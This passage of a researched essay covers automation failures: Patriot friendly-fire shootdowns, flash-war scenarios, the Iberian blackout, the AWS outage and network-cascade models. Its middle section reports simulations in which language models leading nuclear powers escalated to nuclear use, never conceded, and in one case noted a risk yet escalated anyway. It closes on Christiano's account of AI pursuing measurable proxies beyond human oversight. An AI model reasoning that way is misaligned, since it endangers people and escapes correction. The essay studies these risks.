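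*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, lists many causes. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the airmen didn't know about. The battery hadn't loaded the codes for a second identification signal. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so its crew had only a radio link through a neighbouring battery and knew little about other aircraft in the area. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were also very broad, because they covered missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have.

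According to the inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide. In *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, the American advocacy group ARI puts the time from detection to impact at less than ten seconds. The inquiry is more reliable on this, since it had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder. It also found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained the crew to fire early and trust the system.

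Commanders then told batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so the computer couldn't fire until someone switched them to "ready". On 2 April a Patriot missile killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot flying an F/A-18 near Karbala in central Iraq.

There are two accounts of how this happened. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), US Central Command concluded that two batteries and a command centre had mistaken the aircraft for an Iraqi missile. Their reports reinforced one another, and the centre ordered two launches. In Hawley's account, radar interference had created a false missile track, and nobody at the centre meant to fire yet when an officer ordered the launchers to "ready". But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The Patriot missile searched for its target with its own radar,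 found no Iraqi missile and homed in on the F/A-18.

If Hawley is right, the precaution commanders added after the first accident helped cause the second, because it meant an ordinary-sounding order could launch a missile. Central Command's account shows a different weakness. Two batteries with the same kind of radar and software can easily make the same mistake, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

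### Two mistakes in 41,000 flights

The Patriot's overall record in the war was good. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that it engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending and destroyed at least eight. The batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions.

But the crews needed to know something else, namely how likely a target was to be friendly once the system had decided to attack it:

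friendly share of targets = friendly aircraft attacked / (friendly aircraft attacked + enemy missiles attacked) = 2 / (2 + 9) ≈ 18%

If Iraq had fired 200 missiles and the batteries had made the same two mistakes, the share of mistaken engagements would have been about 1%. Trusting the computer would then have been sensible. The Board says the Patriot's largely automatic procedures were designed for such heavy attacks. In Iraq, however, friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. A crew can't judge from a weapon's error rate alone how far to trust it, because that also depends on the number of enemy targets.

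The Board recommended giving operators more control. After the second shootdown, the Air Force went further and barred Patriot crews from firing without its permission, even in self-defence.

Hawley doubts that a human supervisor can make such a system safe. Patriot crews usually have too little to do, unlike Waymo's remote assistants, who had too many requests at once during the San Francisco blackout. An American general described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are bad at staying alert for something that almost never happens. Hawley warned the Army about this in 1992, and argues that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

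### Flash wars and flash crashes

In a "flash war", opposing machines would respond to each other so quickly that a small clash grew into a large one before leaders could intervene. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* lists this among the dangers that many analysts expect from military AI. An essay from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes a hypothetical conflict between two countries that use AI agents for cyber attack and defence. The attacking agent learns that aggression gets it into more networks, the defending agent learns that hitting back works better than blocking, and their fight starts to cause damage in the real world. A flash war that ended in a large nuclear exchange would cause societal breakdown by almost any definition.

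SIPRI cites the stock market crash of 2010 as a precedent. The comparison is good in one important way, because autonomous weapons that work properly alone could also fail when they interact. These failures would be even harder to find in advance than in a market, since no government can test its weapons against an enemy's secret software.

The comparison is weaker when it comes to speed, at least for weapons that have to travel. A rough measure of the danger is:

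exchanges before leaders can act = time leaders need / time each exchange takes

Suppose leaders need ten minutes to understand what is happening and order a halt. Cyber agents that respond to each other every two seconds will complete 300 exchanges in that time. Armies firing missiles that fly for five minutes will complete only two, and their supply of missiles is limited.

A war is harder to stop than a market crash, though. An exchange can pause trading for five seconds and cancel the worst trades afterwards, but no equivalent body can pause the fighting or cancel the worst attacks. Casualties also tend to make people want revenge, whereas falling prices eventually attract buyers.

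Nuclear weapons that would survive a surprise attack give a government strong protection against haste, because it can wait to find out what happened and still retaliate later. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that the effect of AI on the risk of war will depend fundamentally on these "second-strike" forces. A flash war therefore seems most plausible in cyberspace, or between drones and missile defences at close range. It could spread to nuclear weapons if an attack seemed to threaten a country's ability to retaliate, or if governments automated the decision to launch.

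### RAND's game with automated forces

The American research institute RAND explored this danger in a war game with human players, which it described in a 2020 report. China faced the United States and its allies in East Asia, and both sides had many autonomous systems. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese organisation, gives a move-by-move account.

In one war game, Japan and the United States held naval exercises with their ships' missile defences set to fire automatically. China only watched at first, but its AI then sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which baffled the American players. When this failed, China stopped Japanese civilian ships from leaving port and sank an uncrewed cargo ship. Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt China's submarines, and China shot down some of their unmanned aircraft. The allies responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine,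 which caused the first deaths. China then launched a full-scale missile attack on the allied fleets, which withdrew.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to unintended escalation. In the Sasakawa account, two other causes look at least as important. The Americans couldn't work out what the AI's blockade was meant to achieve, and China may have thought attacking unmanned vehicles was low-risk because nobody would die.

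According to RAND, escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and machines do the fighting, because people can hold back and a lost drone gives little reason for revenge. The riskiest arrangement is the reverse, with machines deciding and people in the line of fire. China was closer to that arrangement in RAND's war game, but it also kept the initiative while the more cautious allies mostly reacted. This gives each side a reason to choose the more dangerous arrangement. However, the result comes from one game, and other players might have behaved differently.

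### Language models in charge of nuclear powers

In 2024 Rivera and colleagues put language models in charge of simulated countries and found that several tended to escalate, as Payne recounts in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and reacted strongly to small changes in how the scenario was presented.

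Payne, who teaches at King's College London, thought such games were too short or simple to show how reputations form over a long crisis. Payne's own experiment used three newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They played 21 games as the leaders of rival nuclear powers, against each other and against copies of themselves. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally an "accident" replaced the chosen action with a more aggressive one, and the opponent couldn't tell that it was unintended.

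The models used nuclear weapons often. In this table, "tactical" means limited use of nuclear weapons, and "strategic" means large attacks on the other country.

| Model | Reached tactical nuclear use | Reached strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model played a side 14 times, so the figures for all-out war represent one case for Gemini and two for GPT-5.2. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, but in both of GPT-5.2's cases the model had chosen a less extreme action and an accident escalated it to all-out war.

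In roughly 650 moves, none of the models chose any of the eight options that involved conceding something, even when losing badly. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent backed down only 25% of the time.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when the scenario had a deadline. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its appearances and lost every game against the other models. With a deadline, it used them every time and won 75% of those games. In one game, Claude was close to victory on the second-to-last turn and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. Payne concludes that a model that seems safe without time pressure may be dangerous with it. The deadlines came with different storylines, so Payne can't fully separate the effects of the two.

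### What a game shows about a real command

These results are weak evidence of how often an AI commander would use nuclear weapons in a real crisis. Every game ended with a winner and a loser, so conceding had little appeal. In a real crisis, both governments can benefit from avoiding a war. Payne's instructions also described one of the leaders as unpredictable, which accounts for some of the erratic play.

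The models may also have escalated because of what they were trained on. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, point out that the classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and very little has been written about how to accept defeat. To deter enemies, governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, and they express their doubts in private, where models can't learn from them. Panda and Reddie think games between models teach us about the models, not about how human leaders would behave.

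Two of Payne's findings seem likely to carry over to real work, which matters if armies plan to use the models. A model's behaviour can change completely depending on how somebody describes the situation, and a model can identify a risk without acting on it. In one game, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks" of escalation and escalated dramatically on the same turn.

Armies are also more likely to ask a model for advice than to let it launch weapons. The danger would then be much like the one in 2003, when a tired officer trusted a machine's confident output. Payne's games can't show how a model's advice affects human decisions because no people took part. A more useful experiment would give some teams of human players a model's advice and others none, then compare how far they escalate.

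### How much autonomy weapons have in current wars

At the UN's talks in November 2026, over 100 countries pushed for binding rules and cited AI-powered weapons already in use in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, according to Mills (2026), in *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028*. "AI-powered" can describe software that suggests targets to an officer, who decides whether to attack. It can also describe a drone that steers itself over the last stretch toward a vehicle its pilot has picked, or a weapon that searches an area and chooses what to hit. Only this last kind meets the US military's definition of an autonomous weapon, which is one that can select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated.

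It is unclear how often weapons in these wars choose their own targets. Armies have little reason to publish this, and the wreckage of a drone rarely shows whether a person or the machine made the final decision. Even the cause of a well-publicised accident can be hard to establish. When friendly fire brought down three F-15 jets over Kuwait, New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* left open whether the shots came from a Kuwaiti fighter or a Patriot battery, and why identification had failed.

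Weapons are probably becoming more autonomous, however. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) says the US Department of War is moving aggressively to field weapons that can attack by themselves, with orders to adopt AI at "wartime speed". American policy requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it doesn't require a person to approve each shot. The Modern War Institute at West Point warns that commanders may keep formal authority while the machine makes the real decision in the seconds before anyone can step in.

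### The case for autonomous weapons

Although Hawley has doubts about automation, he accepts that intercepting a ballistic missile is too fast and complex for a person to control each step. Patriots engaged nine missiles in 2003, and none of those missiles killed anyone in the coalition.

Autonomous weapons could also save soldiers' lives by going where an army would otherwise have to send people. A machine that keeps working when the enemy jams its radio doesn't need a pilot nearby. Autonomous weapons may also spare civilians. A robot can hold its fire until a target is clearly identified, because losing it costs only money, while a soldier who waits that long may die. If its sensors are good enough, it could also hit a single vehicle with a small charge where an army might otherwise shell the whole street. People make serious mistakes too. In the same war in which Patriots shot down friendly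 aircraft, an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

Supporters also argue that human judgment doesn't have to come at the last second. In an example from Small Wars Journal (2026), a commander lets a weapon attack enemy armoured vehicles for one hour inside a fixed area, with rules on how certain it must be and when to stop. That may be a better use of judgment than asking an exhausted operator to click "approve" with only seconds to decide.

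This is a good argument, but the weapon can avoid wrong targets only as well as its rules allow. People also set the Patriot's criteria in advance, and the British inquiry found them much too broad for the war the crews were fighting.

### The case for a ban

The precision argument depends on machines being able to tell soldiers from civilians in places their designers never saw. ARI points out that autonomy is most useful in the conditions where it is hardest to correct. If jamming has cut a drone's connection, nobody can call it back. (ARI itself wants American law to require a minimum of human involvement in decisions to kill, which is less than a ban.)

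Autonomous weapons are also vulnerable to common-mode failures. A faulty update could make every drone in an army misidentify the same kind of vehicle at the same time.

Holding anyone responsible is also hard. American investigators found no negligence in the Tornado case, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), and Central Command disciplined nobody over the F/A-18. In both cases the crews had largely done what the Army had trained them to do. If a weapon had no crew, even fewer people would be answerable for a wrongful killing.

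The strongest reason to ban autonomous weapons is probably that they could be deliberately misused. A ruler who wants to massacre civilians or seize power currently needs many people to carry out the orders, and some of them may refuse. With autonomous weapons, the ruler would need only a few people to set the harmful goal.

Much of the disagreement arises because people have different weapons in mind. The case for autonomy is very strong for a missile defence system that runs for a short time and shoots only at missiles, but weak for cheap drones that hunt people across a city. A treaty could ban weapons that target people without human approval, and limit where and for how long other autonomous weapons may operate. Requiring a person to be present would achieve much less. Hawley has seen the American rule of "positive human control" met by little more than "a warm body" at the controls.

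### The UN talks after November 2026

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN for 13 years, mostly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts especially cruel or indiscriminate arms. Its members decide by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal.

Supporters of a new treaty hoped that a five-day review conference in Geneva would agree to start negotiations. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and in the early hours of 21 November it refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the failure to American opposition, and Mills names Israel as another opponent.

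The members agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". A group of experts will keep drafting it until 2028 and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, called this "an empty agreement" that would drag out the discussions for years. The outcome also missed a deadline that the UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, had set for binding rules.

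Countries that want a ban could write their own treaty. In the 1990s, governments frustrated with this same convention went outside it to ban anti-personnel landmines, and most of the world eventually joined them, though the United States and Russia did not. A similar treaty could discourage many armies from buying autonomous weapons and make the weapons harder to sell. It would do less to prevent a flash war, which is most dangerous between the military powers that would probably stay out. Those powers may find it easier to agree on narrower measures, such as keeping people in charge of nuclear launches and setting up a direct line for explaining that an attack was a machine's mistake.

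## Blackouts and cloud outages: how far technical failures spread

Ordinary technical faults have disrupted far more people's lives than AI agents have so far. In April 2025 a blackout cut off power to more than 50 million people in Spain and Portugal. That October a fault at Amazon disrupted many online services for much of a day. No AI agent caused either failure, or the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, but we can learn from all three how far a failure spreads through the systems society relies on, and what stops it.

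### The Amazon outage of 20 October 2025

AWS, Amazon's cloud division, rents computers and databases to other companies. At 2:48 a.m. local time on 20 October, one of its databases, DynamoDB, became unreachable in Northern Virginia. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the cause was a conflict between two copies of the same program.

Computers find an online service by looking up its name in a directory, which gives its numerical address. DynamoDB's addresses change constantly as AWS adds and replaces equipment, so programs update the directory without a person approving each change. One program writes lists of addresses to use, called plans. AWS runs three copies of a second program, called Enactors, to put the plans into effect, so that if one fails the others can carry on.

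Just before the outage, one Enactor was running unusually slowly. It had checked only at the start of its work that its plan was newer than the one in use. By the time it reached DynamoDB's main entry, a second Enactor had installed a much newer plan and was starting to delete old ones. The slow Enactor replaced the new plan with its own older one. The second Enactor then deleted that older plan, which wiped every address in the entry and left the directory in a state that none of the Enactors could repair. Engineers had to fix it by hand.

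Both Enactors followed their rules, as the trading programs did in the Flash Crash. They could conflict only because AWS had added backup copies to make the service more reliable, the kind of side effect Charles Perrow warned about.

Engineers found the cause within 50 minutes and restored the addresses after just over two and a half hours. The rest of the recovery took nearly 12 hours.

The longest delays involved EC2, the service that rents out virtual computers. EC2's management system uses DynamoDB to track its physical servers, and it had lost its connection to many of them. When the database came back, the management system tried to reconnect to all of them at once. There were so many that attempts timed out before finishing and were added back to the queue, so the system made no progress. AWS had no established procedure for this. Its engineers tried several fixes before they limited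 new requests and restarted some of the managing computers, which cleared the queue.

New virtual computers could then start, but a second backlog left many without a working network connection. Automatic health checks treated this as a fault and kept removing healthy equipment from service. Almost ten hours after the outage began, engineers switched off the automatic removal, and the connection errors stopped.

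Some callers to companies that ran their call centres on AWS heard busy tones or silence. The messaging app Signal was down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*. For almost three hours, AWS customers couldn't report problems through its support site. The site had moved to another region as planned, but a faulty account check then locked out legitimate users. In its report, AWS mentions no deaths and doesn't say how many people the outage affected.

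Virtual computers that were already running kept working during the outage, and customers with copies of their data in other regions could still use those copies. AWS switched off the address-updating programs worldwide until it could fix them. It also promised to limit how much equipment the health checks can remove, and to test how EC2 recovers from a failure as well as how it handles growth.

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and some hospitals postponed treatment. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in less than an hour and a half, but this didn't help most of the computers that had already crashed. Staff had to restart many of them one by one and delete the bad file, which took some organisations days. The computers failed together because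 they all ran the same supplier's software, an example of a common-mode failure.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

The power grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed at 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025. It was Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years, according to *28 April 2025 Blackout*, in which ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, summarises an expert panel's final report. Parts of Portugal had no power for up to 12 hours and parts of Spain for up to 16, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

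The grid failed because its voltage rose too high. Equipment disconnects itself when the voltage gets high enough to damage it. Operators hold the voltage down partly by having equipment absorb reactive power, which is energy that flows back and forth in the grid without doing useful work. On 28 April, Spain's grid couldn't absorb enough of it in time.

In the half hour before the collapse, power flows in the grid twice swung back and forth. Operators in Spain and France stopped the swings by cutting exports and reconnecting power lines. These steps also raised the voltage, because lines that carry less power absorb less reactive power. Operators had also disconnected some reactors, which are devices that absorb reactive power, because the voltage was sometimes low during the swings.

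At 12:32 the voltage began to climb. Large wind and solar plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts. Spanish rules made most of them absorb reactive power in proportion to their output instead of adjusting to the voltage, so they absorbed less when the grid needed them to absorb more. Some rooftop solar panels also switched off, and grid operators could neither see nor control them.

ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) lists the large disconnections that came next. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected, cutting off 355 megawatts of generation. Nineteen seconds later the grid lost 727 megawatts near Badajoz, and within another two seconds, 928 megawatts across several provinces. Each loss removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected, until the whole system was down by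 12:33:24.

Spain and Portugal had automatic defences designed to disconnect some customers when generation falls short. These worked as designed but couldn't stop a collapse driven by high voltage. Disconnecting customers can even raise the voltage, because it leaves the lines more lightly loaded.

Spain still had reactors that could have absorbed more reactive power, but people were too slow to connect them, because someone had to decide to connect each one and then switch it on. At 12:32, about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected, and there was no time to add the rest. The panel therefore recommends controlling the reactors automatically, which would give machines more autonomy. AWS, by contrast, responded to its outage by switching an automatic system off. Both decisions make sense. A person can't react in time to a voltage surge that lasts seconds, but having someone check a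 list of internet addresses before a program deletes it does no serious harm.

### The dispute over renewable energy

Many people blamed Spain's heavy use of solar and wind power for the blackout. *Spanish blackout 2025* (Malý, 2025) describes a study by Luis Rouco Rodríguez, a professor at Comillas Pontifical University in Madrid, that put the grid's inertia about 35% below the recommended level. Inertia resists sudden changes in the grid's frequency. It comes mostly from the heavy spinning parts of conventional power stations, and solar panels have no such parts.

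The panel tested this explanation in simulations. With more inertia, Spain and Portugal would still have fallen out of step with the rest of Europe because the generators disconnected so quickly, but more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Damián Cortinas, ENTSO-E's president, said the problem was voltage control, not renewables, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026).

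The simulations are good evidence against low inertia as the main cause, but Cortinas's distinction is a little too simple. Voltage control was weak partly because of how Spain ran its renewable plants, and also because several large conventional plants often absorbed less reactive power than the rules required, without penalty. Modern solar and wind plants can help control voltage if the rules require it.

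The blackout resembles the accidents Perrow called "normal", because many small weaknesses combined faster than anyone could understand them. But it was probably avoidable. Spain let its main lines run at up to 435 kilovolts, and some generators only had to stay connected up to that voltage, which left no safety margin. Some disconnected even earlier than the rules allowed. The panel also found that the causes were remarkably similar to those of a 2024 grid failure in southeast Europe, so Europe's grid operators had already had a warning.

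### Restarting two countries' power grids

Most power stations need electricity to start. After a total blackout, operators can import power from a neighbouring country or do a "black start", using the few plants that can start without outside power. They then connect customers and other power stations gradually, because a small grid collapses easily if supply and demand don't match.

Spain restored its grid using both power from neighbouring countries and black starts, in which plants restart without outside power. A line from France was working again 11 minutes after the collapse and one from Morocco 20 minutes after that, according to ENTSO-E (2025). Several Spanish hydroelectric plants managed black starts, but attempts to rebuild the grid from local plants failed in Galicia, Andalusia and several other areas, which had to wait for power from neighbouring areas. Portugal's two black-start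 plants failed at first. One started after 4 p.m. and the other after 5 p.m. Portugal's recovery sped up when a line from Spain came back at 6:36 p.m.

The transmission grid was fully restored in Portugal at 12:22 a.m. and in Spain at about 4 a.m. By 7 a.m. Spain was meeting 99.95% of demand, according to its grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025).

Phone failures slowed the restart. The national grid operators could still talk to each other, but many power stations and local distribution companies lost their voice connections. The restart would have been much slower if France and Morocco had also lost power.

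### The death toll

Officials in Spain and Portugal reported eight deaths. Three were members of one family in a small town in Galicia, according to heise online's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal*. One of them, aged 81, needed a ventilator, so the family ran a petrol generator during the blackout, and the fumes killed all three.

The true death toll was probably higher than the recorded one, because nobody would list a heart attack as a blackout death even if the ambulance came late. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) used data from 2010 to 2024 to estimate how many people would have died without the blackout. It found about 167 extra deaths in Spain over the day of the blackout and the next two (95% interval 28 to 300), more than half of them among women aged 85 and over. It found no clear increase in Portugal.

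An earlier Spanish study, *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025), found a similar number of extra deaths, 147 over three days, but the estimate was less certain, with an interval that included zero. Konstantinoudis and Riou also found no clear increase over the whole week. Some of those who died may have been so frail that they would have died a few days later anyway, or the effect may be harder to detect over a longer period.

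The weather on 28 April was mild, and a blackout during a summer heatwave in Seville could be far deadlier even if it lasted no longer. Konstantinoudis and Riou cite research linking the 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States to a 25% rise in deaths from non-accidental causes, compared with a 2.4% rise in deaths from all causes in Spain.

According to *Blackout in Spain* (Castro-Delgado, Azeli and colleagues, 2025), calls to the emergency number also failed in some areas, most petrol stations couldn't pump fuel, and rescuers had to free many people from lifts. None of Spain's ambulance services had a plan for a blackout. Some had older radios that would still work, but their staff often didn't know how to use them.

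### Why networks that depend on each other can collapse suddenly

Power stations need communications to coordinate, and communications need power. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009), published in Nature in 2010, models how this mutual dependence changes the effect of random failures.

Imagine a network of power stations, or nodes, joined at random by an average of k links each. Some fail at random, and a fraction p survive. A surviving station works only if it is still connected to the main cluster, the one large group of stations that hangs together. If S is the share of all stations that end up working, then:

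S = p × (1 − e^(−kS))

The part in brackets is the chance that a station has at least one link to the main cluster. When S is very small, this chance is about kS, so the cluster can exist only if p × k is greater than 1. The network therefore keeps a main cluster as long as more than 1/k of its stations survive.

Now add a communications network of the same size, also with k links per node. Each power station depends on one communications node, and that node depends on the station. Both must belong to the main cluster of their own network, or both stop working. The chance in brackets now applies twice:

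S = p × (1 − e^(−kS))²

If nodes have an average of four links each (k = 4) and 1% of them are working, a node has about a 4% chance of a link to the main cluster. The chance that both the node and its partner have such a link is about 0.15%. A small cluster therefore collapses, so the working part of the two networks must be either large or zero. It can be large only if p, the fraction of nodes that survive the initial failure, is at least about 2.4554/k.

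With four links per node, a single network needs 25% of its nodes to survive the first failure, while the interdependent pair needs about 61%. The equations give these results:

| Nodes that survive the first failure | Still working in a single network | Still working in two interdependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 65% | 56% |
| 62% | 55% | 37% |
| 61% | 54% | 0% |
| 30% | 9% | 0% |

The drop from 37% to nothing is the most worrying result. A single network gets worse gradually, which gives its operators some warning, but an interdependent pair can lose a few more nodes and collapse completely. In simulations by Havlin, Araújo and colleagues (*Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks*, 2010), the damage near this threshold seemed to level off for many rounds before everything failed.

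Mutual dependence also weakens networks that have a few well-connected hubs. On its own, such a network usually withstands random failures, because most of them miss the hubs. But a hub that depends on a poorly connected node in another network fails as soon as that node is cut off.

Unlike real power grids, the model connects power stations at random and has no repair crews. It also ignores voltage, so it couldn't have produced the collapse in Spain, which happened within the grid itself. And it assumes that every node stops working the moment its partner does, although phone masts have batteries and hospitals have generators.

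Havlin and colleagues studied networks in which some nodes can work without a partner. The collapse is still sudden if 80% of the nodes in each network depend on the other, but it is gradual again if only 10% do. Enough backup power can therefore prevent a sudden collapse across the networks, as well as keep individual sites running. The Iberian blackout is encouraging because data centres switched to backup power and the core of the internet kept working, according to emergenCITY's *What happens to the internet when the power goes out*, though a problem with one backup arrangement disrupted global data traffic more than the blackout itself did.

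The 61% figure therefore can't be used to predict when a real country's grid would fail. The model is more useful as a warning that the power grid and the phone network could each look fine when tested separately but be fragile together.

### How people behave when services fail

Disaster researchers have mostly found that people help each other after a disaster, rather than rioting as they do in films when a city loses power. *Looting and Antisocial Behavior in Disasters* (Quarantelli, 1994), which reviews decades of fieldwork, reports that looting is rare in the emergency period after a disaster in developed countries, and that crime as a whole usually falls. Rumours of looting are common, however, and surveys typically find that 70 to 90% of people in a disaster area have heard them.

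Spain fits this pattern. In a survey by CIS, Spain's public polling institute, within days of the blackout, 88.2% of people described the behaviour of their neighbours and others they met as good or very good, and 78% said they hadn't been afraid (*88.2% positively valued civic behavior during the blackout*, 2025). Yet more than a quarter of respondents thought somebody had caused the blackout deliberately.

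Disorder has followed some blackouts and hurricanes, though these cases are exceptions. New York stayed calm during a blackout in 1965, but another in 1977 set off 25 hours of arson and looting, according to Reason magazine. Mass looting broke out on St. Croix, in the US Virgin Islands, after Hurricane Hugo in 1989, and there was some looting in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina in 2005.

*Forecasting Crime During Disaster* (Van Brown, 2026) compares New York in 1977 with New Orleans in 2005 and argues that conditions before a disaster largely determine whether crime follows. The warning signs include high unemployment, high crime and a police force that is unstable or on bad terms with residents. This would explain how the same city could respond so differently to two blackouts. But Van Brown chose two disasters in which crime occurred, so the comparison can't show how often equally troubled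 cities stay calm.

How the authorities respond also seems to matter. Quarantelli attributed the looting on St. Croix partly to government agencies failing to do their jobs. Order is probably most at risk when a place was already deeply unequal and people can see that no help is coming.

Violence at home can also go unseen when the streets are calm. Van Brown notes that requests for restraining orders in Santa Cruz, California, rose by 50% after the 1989 earthquake.

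Officials can do harm by expecting disorder or panic. After Hurricane Katrina, exaggerated beliefs about disorder were used to justify a response based on force instead of aid, which led to many more deaths, according to *Facilitating Collective Psychosocial Resilience in the Public in Emergencies*. *The influence of belief in disaster myths on first responders' decision-making* points out that fear of panic can also lead emergency workers to withhold clear warnings. A government preparing for a long outage should probably focus less on controlling crowds and more on telling people what is happening. Nearly 60% of Spaniards thought their government had told them too little on the day of the blackout.

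Still, a blackout that ends by the next morning provides little evidence of how people would behave in the third week of a longer one. By then they would have run out of food, cash and medicine, and helping a neighbour would require a greater sacrifice.

### What turns a bad day into societal breakdown

The Iberian blackout affected more than 50 million people but came nowhere near societal breakdown, because nearly everything worked again the next day. Four factors limited the damage, and any of them could be absent in another failure.

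The harm from an outage depends most obviously on how long it lasts. Harm jumps whenever a reserve runs out, rather than growing steadily. A portable oxygen concentrator, for example, runs for two to eight hours on its battery. Repairs can also slow down once reserves are gone. In an invented example, restoring a grid takes 10 hours while the repair crews' phones work, the phones last 12 hours, and the work takes three times as long without them. If the damage requires 15 hours of work instead of 10, the crews finish 12 hours' worth before the phones die, and the remaining three hours' worth takes nine. The outage then lasts 21 hours, so 50 percent more damage makes it more than twice as long.

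Simultaneous failures matter because recovery usually depends on outside help. Quarantelli's *Catastrophes Are Different from Disasters*, written for the Social Science Research Council after Katrina, separates the two on roughly this basis. The 1985 Mexico City earthquake destroyed less than 2% of homes, so people who lost theirs could stay with friends and relatives. Hurricane Hugo destroyed or badly damaged over 90% of homes on St. Croix, so few people had anywhere to go. In a catastrophe, nearby towns need help themselves, police and fire stations are damaged too, and most services stop at once. Quarantelli found that individuals still behave well in these conditions, but organisations cope much worse.

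A blackout can last months instead of hours if equipment is damaged. In Spain, generators and transformers disconnected before the high voltage could ruin them. This spread the blackout, but it also let operators switch most of the equipment back on. Large transformers are usually built to order and can take more than a year to replace, so a failure that destroyed dozens of them would be far worse than one that only switched them off.

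A deliberate attack would be more dangerous than an accident, partly because an attacker could obstruct repairs. Nobody was trying to stop engineers from repairing the grid or AWS's software. An attacker could target equipment that is hard to replace and wait for the restart to strike again. AI agents would make it easier to keep attacking throughout a long recovery. But destroying a transformer is much harder than taking over an office network, and nobody has yet shown an AI agent doing it on a working grid.

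Finally, people have to be able to run systems by hand. AWS recovered because its engineers could override the automation, even without a written procedure. Spain's ambulance crews had radios that didn't need the mobile network, but many had rarely used them. Manual backups depend on staff who have practised with them recently, and companies have little reason to pay for practice when the automatic system works every day. This problem will probably grow as AI agents take over more routine work, because fewer people will do that work often enough to stay good at it.

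The expert panel wants power companies to hold realistic black-start tests and joint restart training at least every three years. It also wants grid operators and important power stations to have at least 24 hours of communications that don't depend on public networks. These measures are cheap compared with a long blackout, and they would help whether the cause was a storm, a software fault or an attack. But the panel can't require anyone to adopt them. According to Euronews (2026), a Portuguese minister acknowledged that the country had no action plan for a serious crisis before the blackout. Portugal set up a government operations centre only in November 2025, Euronews reported.

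## The argument that society could break down without one large failure

The Spanish blackout and the break-in at Hugging Face each unfolded over hours or days, and investigators could say roughly when things went wrong. Some writers think society could also break down without any such identifiable moment. People would hand more work and decisions to machines, usually for good reasons, until they could no longer manage without the machines or make the machines serve them. This hasn't happened, so we can judge the argument only by its premises.

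The four best-known versions of this argument appeared between 2019 and 2025. They are mostly about an "existential catastrophe", meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. That is worse than societal breakdown, but most of them include a breakdown along the way.

### Machines that people can no longer do without

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described two linked problems in *What failure looks like* (2019). One is that machines learn by trial and error, which works best for goals that are easy to measure. A police force, for example, can count reported crimes more easily than the crimes it prevents. A machine with the goal of lowering that count might eventually discourage people from reporting crimes. People would catch some of these problems and choose better measures. But once the machines' work became too complicated to follow, people would need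 other machines to check it, and those would also have measurable goals. Meanwhile, most people would be getting richer, so even experts would disagree about whether anything was wrong.

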